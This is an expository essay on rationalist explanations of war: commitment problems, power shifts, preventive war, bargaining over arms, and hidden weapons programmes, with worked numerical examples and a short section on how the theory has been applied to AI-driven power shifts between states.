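# Commitment problems and preventive action when rivals expect a shift in power

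## Why rivals who could strike a deal sometimes fight

A faction is an organised group inside a state that competes for control of it, such as a party, an officer corps, an ethnic network or a company's leadership. Factions sometimes seize power early even though their leaders would keep sharing office if they could and their rival may have done them no harm so far. They fear what the rival will do in a few years, once it has more soldiers, money or votes. The bargaining theory of war explains why such a faction would choose a dangerous and destructive seizure of power over a settlement. Political scientists developed the theory for wars between states and later applied it to coups and civil wars. It treats fighting as a wasteful way to divide something that both sides want.

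### The puzzle of costly fighting

Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so it leaves the two sides with less to divide. Both would be better off if they agreed beforehand to roughly the split they expect from a war and shared what the war would have destroyed. The fact that wars still recur is known as the inefficiency puzzle.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual accounts of war do not explain why two governments failed to settle. Those accounts rely on the facts that no world government punishes states for using force (a condition scholars call anarchy) and that leaders often expect to gain more from a war than they lose. Fearon accepted that some leaders are irrational, and that others enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he wanted to know whether war could still happen without these problems.

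Eleven years later, Powell stated the puzzle in *War as a Commitment Problem* using a simple model with one round of bargaining. A challenger and a defender dispute a territory worth 1 in total. The defender offers the challenger a share, and the challenger accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, but fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. The challenger wins with probability p, so it expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and the defender expects (1 − p)(1 − d).

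If the challenger would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting would destroy a share d = 0.2 of the prize, the challenger expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize from war and the defender expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80 because war destroys the other 0.20. The challenger will refuse any share below 0.48. The defender will refuse to keep less than 0.32, so it will concede at most 0.68. Any division that gives the challenger between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both sides than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so its width equals the share that fighting would destroy.

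This result does not depend on where the border stands today. If the challenger now holds only 0.30, it would rather fight than accept that, but the defender can hand over another 0.18 and still keep 0.52, more than the 0.32 it expects from war. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that even a side certain to lose has something to bargain with, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. With p at 1 in the example, the challenger expects only 0.80 from war, so it would gain from any deal that leaves the defender less than 0.20.

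The model assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing. Powell drops this assumption at the end of his article and finds that war can then occur even without a shift in power. If the two sides must spend more on arms in every period than fighting would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight, provided both are patient enough. President Eisenhower seems to have had this in mind in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

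### Private information

Fearon found two explanations for the puzzle convincing. One is that rivals have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the defender in the example puts its chance of winning at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. It then expects 0.56 from a war, while the challenger still expects 0.48. Together they would need at least 1.04 of a prize worth 1, so no division will satisfy both, even though a bargaining range exists at the true odds.

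Fearon argues that the two governments cannot easily clear this up by talking, because each gains in negotiations from seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more because they had better intelligence and a clearer idea of how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

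War can also follow when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the defender knows only that there is a one-in-four chance that the challenger is stronger than it looks. A stronger challenger would have a 0.8 chance of winning and would reject any offer below 0.64. Offering 0.64 guarantees peace and leaves the defender with 0.36. If the defender offers 0.48 instead, there is a 75% chance that the challenger accepts and the defender keeps 0.52, and a 25% chance that they fight and the defender expects 0.16. The lower offer is worth 0.43 to the defender on average, so a sensible defender makes it and runs a 25% risk of war.

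When Powell wrote, most formal work on war already followed this approach. He credited it with a great deal, but pointed out that its models assume the two sides never fight when they have full information. A defender that knows exactly what the challenger wants always concedes it, however much it is, because a deal saves what war would have destroyed. Powell thought these models explained two things poorly.

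If armies fight to show how strong or stubborn they are, the fighting should stop once they have shown it. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell takes these figures from a study by Fearon, who observed that after a few years the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well. Ignorance of these things may explain how such a war starts, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why the war continues for years.

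The other case is the approach to war in 1939. British and French leaders were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s, and they made growing concessions in the hope of finding one that would satisfy him. The informational account fits these concessions, but it implies that war came because Britain misjudged what Hitler would accept and offered too little. Powell argues instead that war became more likely as the uncertainty shrank. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders grew more confident that they knew whom they were dealing with, and concluded that they would not concede what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs in the East: "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

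Powell presents evidence against this reading in an appendix. Hitler was unsure what Britain would do. He called off the attack on Poland planned for 26 August within hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell grants that everything up to the summer of 1940 is compatible with the view that Hitler gambled on British weakness and would have held back had he known better. He bases his case on Germany's subsequent attack on Britain, which it launched because Britain had plainly refused to give way. I think his argument survives in a narrower form, since Hitler's uncertainty may well explain why war came in 1939 and not some years later. The case shows that missing information is unlikely to be the whole cause, but it does not by itself show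 what the deeper cause was.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A deal would leave both sides better off, but at least one of them will later have reason to break it, and nothing can stop it from doing so. This problem can arise even when the two sides know everything about each other and agree on where the bargaining range lies.

When rivals fight even though they could strike a deal, the cause is often a power shift, a change over time in what each side could secure by force or another unilateral move. In 1914 German leaders feared the consequences of the Russian army's growth. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans, where an aggressive Russian policy threatened to break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger,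 Austria would have had to tolerate more pressure, and Russia would have been tempted to apply it, whatever its leaders had intended when they made the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not claim it was the only cause.

He also corrects a common belief about such cases. The declining side need not expect an attack later on. It fights because it fears the peace that it will have to accept once its rival can dictate the terms. This is the position of the faction described at the outset. Its leaders may be sure that the rival will never shoot or jail them, and still expect to lose their ministries, their budgets and their say one concession at a time. (Why the rival cannot simply pay them enough in advance is a question about many rounds of bargaining, which the one-round model cannot answer.)

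Commitment problems also arise between factions that, unlike states, live under a government. Fearon notes that a well-ordered state makes private violence dangerous by threatening reprisals. But factions compete for control of the government that would have to enforce a deal between them, and a faction that wins the police and the courts has little to fear from them. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and ordinary legislation, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

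### Prizes that cannot be divided

When a prize must go entirely to one side, there might seem to be no deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Two princes cannot each have half the throne of Spain, for example, and two factions cannot easily share a presidency.

Fearon listed indivisible stakes as a third possible explanation for war, though he found it weaker than the others. Rivals can usually pay each other money or link the dispute to a different one. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. When governments fail to use such methods, he suspected that the cause was more often domestic politics than the nature of what they were disputing.

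Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. A war over an indivisible prize is a wasteful kind of lottery. In the running example, the two sides could instead draw lots for the whole territory, giving the challenger a 0.6 chance. The challenger would then expect 0.60 instead of 0.48, and the defender 0.40 instead of 0.32, so both prefer the draw to war. But a challenger that loses the draw holds nothing and can still expect 0.48 from fighting, so it has a reason to ignore the result. Powell compared this with binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

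So the obstacle is again a promise that will not hold, and Powell counts indivisible prizes as commitment problems. I find this persuasive, and it matters a good deal for struggles inside states, where the highest office normally goes to one side at a time. Whether factions can tolerate this depends on whether the loser will accept the result and whether the winner will give the loser a fair chance next time.

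### Preventive and preemptive action

Preventive action is a move that an actor makes now, at some loss to itself, to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Preemptive action is a move made by an actor that thinks its rival is about to strike and sees an advantage in striking first. Newspapers and politicians often confuse the two. Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes them by motive. The preemptor does not want a war but believes one is imminent, while the preventer wants a war soon because it expects a worse war, or a worse bargain, if it waits.

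Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The same problem can arise in Powell's model. Suppose the challenger wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if the defender does. A surprise attack is then worth 0.60 to the challenger and 0.44 to the defender. Because these add up to 1.04 and the prize is worth only 1, no division gives each side as much as it could get by moving first. Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common. He notes that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in quite this way, and he considers preventive motives more important in practice than preemptive ones.

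Levy uses the word "preventive" only for military responses to a shift in military power. Within a state, the same reasoning that it is better to act now than later can lead to moves that involve no fighting. One such move is entrenchment, which means changing rules, posts or control of force so that a faction's hold on power outlasts the support that gave it power. A party that expects to lose office might shield a favourite policy from its successors, even if doing so makes the policy work less well. Factions also entrench themselves simply because they want power, so entrenchment alone does not show a preventive motive.

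Levy cannot think of a war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and he notes that declining states often do nothing. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. A power shift gives a declining state a reason to act early, but the losses and risks of acting may still outweigh it.

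### Why the theory has reached AI

Some writers expect advanced AI to cause a very large and sudden power shift, and have used this theory to assess the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI which speeds up its own improvement could quickly put one state far ahead, and that states with such fears have started preventive wars before. They also see reasons for doubt, including that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, draw on Powell to ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. They write that such a lead may be technically impossible, but that rivals who believe in it might act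 anyway. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's answers and puts more weight on commitment. The war he calls "pre-emptive" is mostly preventive in the terms used above. All of these papers are about states, and much less has been written about factions that might use AI to take over their own country.

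## How an expected shift in power makes promises worthless

A rival that expects to grow stronger has good reason to avoid a fight while it is still weak. It could try to buy off the side it is about to overtake by giving up money or posts today and promising restraint later. But it would have to keep that promise after the balance has changed, when it may be strong enough to break it. Fearon modeled this problem as repeated bargaining between the two sides, and Powell later reworked the model. Powell's version is easier to follow with numbers.

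### The model with a rising rival

Two sides divide a prize worth 1, such as a year's tax revenue, in every period, without end. In each period the declining side offers the rising side a share, and the rising side accepts it or fights. A war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes all that remains from then on. The rising side wins a war with probability p in the first period and p + Δ in any later period. Both sides know all of this from the start.

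How much the rivals care about later periods depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's benefits count relative to this period's. If δ is 0.95, the endless stream of prizes is worth as much as 20 of today's. A stream is simpler to express as a share per period, meaning the constant share that would be worth the same. On this scale, the first period has a weight of 1 − δ, or 0.05, and all later periods together have a weight of δ, or 0.95.

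Suppose p is 0.4 and d is 0.2. If the declining side fights at once, it has a 0.6 chance of winning 80% of the prize, so fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.48.

To find out what waiting is worth, start with the second period and work backwards. Suppose that Δ is 0.4. The rising side will then win a war with probability 0.8, so it can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) = 0.64 from fighting and will refuse anything less. That leaves the declining side with at most 0.36 in every later period. The rising side can make up for this only in the first period, and the most it can do is to leave the declining side the whole prize. So waiting is worth at most

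(1 − δ) + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.392.

Waiting is worth less than the 0.48 the declining side expects from fighting, so it fights. If the shift in power, Δ, is only 0.2, the rising side can later insist on 0.48, leaving the declining side 0.52. Waiting is then worth 0.544, so the declining side waits.

| Rise in the rival's chance (Δ) | Discount factor (δ) | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
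|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.544 | waits |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.392 | fights |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.488 | waits |

As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the first period stops mattering, and the declining side fights if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of after the shift, and the right side is what the war destroys. If d is 0.2, the threshold for Δ is 0.25. When δ is 0.95, the threshold is a little higher, about 0.28, because a generous first period still matters slightly.

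The last row of the table shows that a less patient side may accept a decline that a patient one would fight over. When Δ is 0.4, the declining side waits if δ is below about 0.81. Patience makes cooperation harder here because a patient side cares more about the many bad years to come than about one good year now. People often expect patience to help rivals cooperate, since each has more to lose if the other stops cooperating later.

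### Why the rising side cannot pay enough

Both sides would gain from a deal if they could enforce it. The rising side expects only 0.32 from a war in the first period. Suppose it promised to take 0.45 in every period and leave its rival 0.55. Both would prefer this to fighting, and the rising side might be sincere when it made the promise. But a period later it could get 0.64 by force and would have no reason to keep accepting 0.45. The declining side can foresee this, so the promise is worth nothing to it.

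A large enough payment in the first period would solve the problem because it would not depend on a later promise. At a discount factor of 0.95, fighting is worth 9.6 times the first-period prize to the declining side, while a 0.36 share of the prize in each later period is worth 6.84 times as much as that prize. The rising side would have to make up the difference in the first period by handing over 2.76 times the prize available. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to a shortage of cash, since the rising side will be rich enough later but cannot spend that wealth yet. He suggests that access to credit or foreign aid might help by letting it pay more up front. Hard times make the problem worse because they reduce what the rising side can offer in the first period.

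The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising side gained the same 40 percentage points over twenty periods, two points at a time, and the other numbers stayed the same, the declining side would never fight. It would lose very little by delaying war for another period, and the rising side could always concede enough to make up for that loss.

### Fear of the peace that follows

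The numbers support Fearon's point that a declining side fears a bad peace rather than a later attack. After the shift, the declining side gives its rival 0.64, and the peace lasts. A true assurance that the rival would never attack would not change the declining side's decision to fight before the shift, because peace would still leave it with 0.36.

Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, he writes, it would have controlled enough oil to put great pressure on the United States, which relied on imports, even though it would not have invaded. He adds that this problem did not depend on Saddam Hussein's intentions, because fewer competing sellers would have meant higher prices whatever he wanted.

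In Fearon's model, rivals distrust each other only because one of them will soon be able to demand more. This differs from the more familiar argument that rivals fight because they cannot be sure of each other's motives.

The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side would gain nothing from making larger demands, and the declining side would have no reason to start a war in the first period. But the rising side knows that when the second period comes, the declining side will be better off giving in than fighting.

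### How much depends on who sets the terms

The 0.25 threshold for how much decline a side will tolerate is specific to a version of the model in which the declining side makes all the offers. Even after the shift, that side gives its rival only as much as the rival would get from a war and keeps the rest. In Fearon's original version, the rising side makes the demands, and once it is stronger, it leaves the declining side just enough to prevent a war.

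When Δ was 0.2, the declining side waited. But if the rising side sets the terms after the shift, it will leave the declining side 0.32, which is what that side could then expect from war, instead of 0.52. Waiting is now worth at most 0.354, so the declining side fights.

Fearon also treated the costs of war differently. In his model each side pays a fixed cost once, and the prize itself survives undamaged. If p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances before and after the shift and c is the declining side's cost of war, it attacks when

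δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose that the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.40 to just 0.45, and that a war would do the declining side damage worth a whole period's prize. With δ at 0.95, the left side of the inequality is 0.0275 and the right side is 0.0025, so the declining side attacks. The damage happens only once, so it matters little to a patient side with an endless series of prizes at stake.

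Whether a shift of five points or thirty is enough to lead to war depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how long the damage would last and how the rivals would bargain afterwards. The model is more useful for explaining what pushes rivals towards war than for predicting when they will fight.

### The general condition

Powell also put the argument in a general form that covers struggles inside states. It applies when two actors divide benefits over time and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each must also be able to secure a share by acting alone, for example through a war, a coup or a law that is hard to repeal, and doing so must destroy part of the benefits. Powell writes Mⱼ(t) for actor j's lock-in payoff, which is what j can expect to get by acting alone at time t, after subtracting what the action destroys.

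Let B be the value of the whole stream of benefits, and suppose that actor 1 is rising. Next period it can secure M₁(t+1) without anyone's consent, so no promise to accept less is believable. The most it can credibly offer actor 2 is all of today's prize plus whatever will be left over later, which is 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If actor 2 can lock in more than that, it acts at once. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition:

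δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what the two rivals save by not fighting.

In the running example B is 20, and the two sides could lock in 6.4 and 9.6, so peace saves a surplus of 4. With Δ at 0.4, the rising side's lock-in payoff doubles to 12.8 in the next period, which is worth 12.16 today. The shift is therefore 5.76, which exceeds the surplus by 1.76. The declining side needs 2.76 in the first period, so giving it that period's whole prize, worth 1, falls short by the same 1.76.

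The condition guarantees a fight, but the two sides can also fight when it isn't met. When Δ is 0.2, for example, the shift is only 2.72, well below the surplus of 4. They still fight if the rising side will set the terms later, because it will then keep the surplus for itself.

### Striking first

Powell used the condition to show that preemptive wars have the same structure as preventive ones, even though neither side's army needs to grow. Suppose that one side wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does. Choosing to negotiate shifts power to the rival, because the rival can then strike first, and the first side's chance of winning drops by 2f.

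Very patient rivals will fight if 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. This is the earlier rule with 2f in place of Δ. In the earlier example of a surprise attack that left no room for a deal, the gap was 0.30, above the threshold of 0.25.

A smaller advantage leaves some room for a deal. Suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 otherwise. It would need at least 0.52 to hold back, and the defender could concede up to 0.64. Without any first-strike advantage, the range would be wider, from 0.48 to 0.68. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages usually matter because they shrink the set of deals that both sides would keep, which makes it easier for some other problem to cause a war. He suggests that this happened in 1914, when leaders saw such a large advantage in striking first that a few steps to show resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

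He also points out that some things people call offensive advantages don't have this effect. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range of deals narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may even become more cautious.

Repeated dealings do not help here either. Rivals who meet often can usually deter betrayal by retaliating in kind, but a side eliminated by a surprise attack cannot retaliate.

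### Concessions that make a rival stronger

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights has a military advantage, so giving them up would invite further demands. Fearon (1996) notes in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that political parties face a similar problem when they negotiate an electoral system, since the outcome affects how strong each will be in the legislature. The weaker side might therefore refuse every concession and fight.

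In Fearon's model, one state demands territory in each period, and its chance of winning a war in the next period depends on how much territory it holds. If it can demand pieces of any size, and its chance of winning changes smoothly with its territory, the two states never fight. The demanding state can always find a piece so small that its rival would rather give it up than go to war. The rival becomes slightly weaker, but it gets another period of peace with the land it still has.

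The pieces of territory that the weaker side gives up can be very small. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor δ is 0.95, and that a war would harm the weaker side as much as losing the whole territory for one period. The weaker side will give up 0.0025 of the territory in each period. If the land had no effect on military power, it would give up 0.05 at once, twenty times the amount it gives up per period when land does affect power. The fear of future weakness therefore makes the weaker side bargain much harder, but does not make it fight.

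In the example, the weaker side starts with half the territory and loses all of it after 200 periods without any fighting. Fearon shows that the outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more land makes a big difference, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If it makes little difference, the concessions usually stop at a fairly equal division that both accept.

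War becomes possible again when power changes in jumps. By giving up one more mile, a state may lose a river or mountain pass it needs to defend the rest of its territory. The state that gains the pass would have to promise not to use its new advantage, and nobody could enforce that promise. The same can happen when concessions can't be made in small steps, as might be the case if there are only a few electoral systems to choose from. A state that cares enough about the future may then refuse even the smallest available concession, and its rival may fight to get it.

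The size of the jump needed again depends on who sets the terms. Powell showed that a jump of any size can be enough if the side gaining ground makes the demands and both sides are very patient. If the side losing ground makes them, the rival's chance has to jump by at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the running example. He doubts that geography often produces jumps that large.

Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands may be an example of a commitment problem. Stalin seems to have wanted the islands to help defend Leningrad, but according to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more. Both governments wanted to avoid the war that followed. Fearon says the commitment problem may have contributed to it, and that private information also made a settlement harder to reach.

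### What the model leaves out

Fearon and Powell's main models have two actors, each of which behaves like a single person, although real governments and parties contain people who want different things. Both actors know the present odds and how they will change. No court or outside power can enforce a deal between them. If one could hold the rising side to its promise of 0.45, there would be no reason to fight.

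The basic version also takes the shift as given, although rivals can often speed up their own rise or hold it back. In his chapter on shifting power, Powell considers this a reason for doubt, because his condition seems to require a very large shift, and a side that saw one coming would normally spend more on arms to offset it. He also regrets that the model has only two actors. With three, one could change sides and suddenly make another much stronger, which might explain where such large shifts come from. He cites Fearon and Laitin's study of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting. Most of those changes did not seem to be a response to how the war was going.

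Powell considers it an open question how much conflict this mechanism explains. Fearon was more confident and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But even in 1914, Fearon's main example, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down without a war.

### How such wars end

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a different objection, that a good explanation of war must also account for how the war ends, because fighting has to remove whatever stopped the two sides from making a deal. In the standard model, fighting does this only when one side eliminates the other. But of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended while both sides were still able to fight. If these rivals could settle with the commitment problem still in place, it is hard to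 see why that problem would have prevented a settlement at the start.

To solve this, they replaced the single decisive war with a series of battles and let the two sides negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. If one side attacks while the other is not fighting, only the victim can collapse, and the survivor takes everything left. A peace deal must therefore give each side enough to forgo a surprise attack.

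While there is still a lot left to take, no deal can make peace more attractive than a surprise attack. Suppose each battle has a one-in-five chance of ending in collapse. The two sides are then certain to keep fighting as long as the prize and their combined resources are enough for 26 more battles. Once fighting has used up enough of these, the power shift is smaller, so a surprise attack is less tempting and peace becomes possible.

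Even then, the two sides need to deter each other from breaking the peace. The best deterrent would be the threat of a long and ruinous war, but neither side can make that threat believable, because both would want to settle again as soon as they could. Leventoğlu and Slantchev find that peace is therefore possible only at certain moments. By the time it comes, each side may be worse off than if it had given up the whole prize at the beginning.

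Their answer fits surprise attacks better than long-term decline. They say it has wider implications, but in their model the shift shrinks because there is less left to seize. A rival that is growing because of its population or technology may well keep growing while both sides use up their resources. Powell's explanation in *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (2012) suits such cases better. He argues that one purpose of fighting is to hold off the shift itself, and he links this to the fact that many wars end in a settlement. If a war has stopped the rival's rise, the rival's promises become more believable because it no longer expects to be in a better position to break them.

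## Power shifts that are chosen, hidden or misjudged

A rising side that foresees an attack could try to avoid it by slowing its own rise. In the running example, the declining side fights because the rising side's chance of winning is about to go from 0.4 to 0.8, and the rising side can then expect only 0.32 from the war. If the rising side could hold its future chance down to 0.68, the declining side would wait, and the rising side would get about 0.52. The rising side would gain a lot by weakening itself a little, so the theory has to explain why it would ever fail to do so.

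### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, added bargaining over military power to the theory. He begins with a two-period model in which the side about to grow stronger proposes a division of territory, and the other side accepts it or fights. The declining side has only one later period to worry about, so it fights only if its rival's chance of winning will more than double. Chadefaux then lets the two sides bargain over military resources as well as territory, and their division of these resources in the first period determines each side's chance of winning a war in the second.

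With this change, war never happens, however large or sudden the shift would have been. The rising side gives up enough arms to keep its later demands tolerable. The declining side does not have to trust a promise of restraint, because its rival will lack the means to demand more. Chadefaux concludes that a power shift between two states cannot by itself explain a war. Something must also have stopped them from negotiating over the shift, or made such a deal too costly.

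States do sometimes bargain in this way. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would have no reason to attack. In the Washington treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their fleets at a time when the United States was on course to overtake Britain. The United States alone scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could give members early warning if one of them cheated, though it could not use force against the cheater. It also let the German economy grow without letting Germany rearm unnoticed.

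These examples show that states negotiate over power, but not that they would otherwise have fought. Few people now think Britain and the United States were close to war in the 1920s. Chadefaux replies that the tension was serious at the time, and quotes a senior British official who refused to call such a war unthinkable. But the official wrote this in 1927, five years after the treaty, which had evidently not removed the tension.

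### When rivals cannot trade power away

A state cannot hand over its soldiers' training, morale or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because these qualities mostly make weapons and territory more valuable, so a state with better crews could agree to have fewer ships. He sees a more serious problem with power that comes in large units, such as a first nuclear weapon. A state may provoke an attack by keeping its nuclear programme, but abandoning it may leave the state so weak that it needs guarantees from its rival.

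Wealth causes a different problem because it can buy both weapons and a higher standard of living. A state rising through economic growth could scrap some tanks and still overtake its neighbours later. To reassure them, it might have to give up some of that growth, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would do so.

Chadefaux also shows that Fearon's result about small concessions of territory depends on both states caring equally about the future. A declining state that cares a lot about the future will want a large concession now to protect its later position. A patient rival is willing to make one because it expects to win the territory back as it grows, but an impatient rival would rather fight. If autocrats are more patient than elected leaders, the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. Chadefaux is cautious about this because nobody can directly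 observe how much a government cares about the future.

Disarming to reassure one neighbour makes a state weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a state bargains with a neighbour on either side, one of which is in decline. The concessions needed to satisfy the declining neighbour can weaken the state so much in its dealings with the other neighbour that it prefers war. He leaves out alliances, which might change this result.

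Leaders may also be punished at home for giving up some of their country's power. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians regarded the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and someone tried to assassinate Hamaguchi, the prime minister whose government signed it, that year. Even when a leader stays in office after such a deal, a successor may rebuild whatever the leader agreed to scrap.

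### Other ways to make waiting worthwhile

A rising side that cannot reduce its power could instead borrow against its future gains and use the money to pay its rival now. In an example from Krainin, Ramsay and Wang's *War with Sovereign Debt*, the rising state will have an even chance of winning a war after the shift, and the war would cost it half a year's benefits. The benefits it could secure by force after the shift are worth about nine years' benefits today. If it could borrow against all of this, it would have about ten times as much to offer as in the standard model.

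Lenders will not always provide that much. A state that fails to become stronger may be unable to repay them, so they charge more or refuse to lend when the rise is uncertain. Krainin and his colleagues find that, among shifts of the same expected size, unlikely but extreme ones are therefore the most dangerous. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme, which is fairly unlikely to succeed in any given year but would shift power a great deal if it did.

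A rising state may also be able to reduce what its rival would gain by defeating it. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, argue that it might keep costly trade barriers for this purpose. Suppose that barriers reduce the prize in the running example by a quarter, and that a war would leave them in place forever. Fighting is then worth 0.36 to the declining side instead of 0.48. If there is no war, the rising side can remove the barriers once the shift is over. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.38 to the declining side, so it waits.

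Liu and Wen apply this to trade between the United States and China. They argue that barriers made a trade war unattractive until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them helped cause the 2018 tariffs. The order of events fits their argument, but many other things could have contributed to the tariffs in the 17 years between. They also cite Schram, who found that a declining side can sometimes avoid a full war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise.

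### Why a visible arms programme need not lead to war

In Chadefaux's model, each side can see what arms the other has. Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied rivals that might arm in secret. According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they start from the claim that economic growth usually changes the balance of power slowly. Shifts large and fast enough to cause war are, in their view, nearly always endogenous, meaning that they result from a state's choice, such as starting an arms programme.

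Kocher compares Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and West German economies were growing quickly relative to the American economy, but neither country built a large military or nuclear weapons, and Washington did not regard them as security threats. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position by protecting it from an American invasion.

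Arms programmes take time to produce results, so a rival can attack before they do. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will stay at 0.4 unless it starts a programme, which would raise the chance to 0.8 in the next period. If the declining side sees the programme begin, it will attack, because fighting is worth 0.48 to it and waiting is worth at most 0.392. The rising side would then expect 0.32 from the war and would have wasted the money spent on the programme. It could have had 0.32 in peace by doing nothing, so it does not start the programme.

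If war would be so destructive that the declining side would rather accept the shift, the rising side could build its weapons openly without being attacked. So when both sides can see the programme and know how the other will respond, the threat of attack either prevents the programme or isn't credible. The rising side still cannot commit to using its new power with restraint, but this leads to war only if something else also goes wrong.

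Kocher thinks this should ease fears of an American preventive war against China. China acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and Washington would notice an attempt to build a navy with global reach decades before it succeeded. But even when a government can see its rival building ships, war is still possible if it misjudges when they will be ready, or if the rival wrongly assumes that it would never attack.

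### How states that are not arming come under attack

The threat of attack works less well if a state can hide its programme. In the example, a state that arms secretly and escapes attack gets about 0.62, almost twice what it gets by staying unarmed. Its rival knows this, so it cannot safely take a lack of evidence as proof that there is no programme.

Suppose the declining side sees nothing unusual and has to guess whether its rival is arming. If the rival has no programme, the declining side can keep 0.68 in every period. If the rival has one, the declining side will get 0.68 now and only 0.36 from then on, worth about 0.38 overall. Fighting is worth 0.48. The declining side should therefore attack once it thinks there is more than about a 66% chance that its rival is arming. If it correctly puts the chance at 70%, three in ten of its attacks will hit a rival that has no programme.

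Mistaken preventive attacks become more common when war is less destructive. If fighting destroys 10% of the prize instead of 20%, the declining side will attack even when it sees only a 29% chance that its rival is arming. At that threshold, about seven in ten attacks hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that states are more likely to attack targets that are not building weapons when preventive war is more effective.

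An innocent state also has trouble proving its innocence. Iran has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful, but as Kocher points out, it would say the same thing if it wanted a bomb. Inspections could help if they covered every place where weapons might be, but a state that fears invasion may not want outsiders to learn how weak it is.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main case. The Bush administration invaded partly because it believed that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, but he had no such programme. An account in which states fight only after a rival begins to arm cannot explain this war. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the United States was willing to invade without being sure what Iraq was doing because it expected to win quickly.

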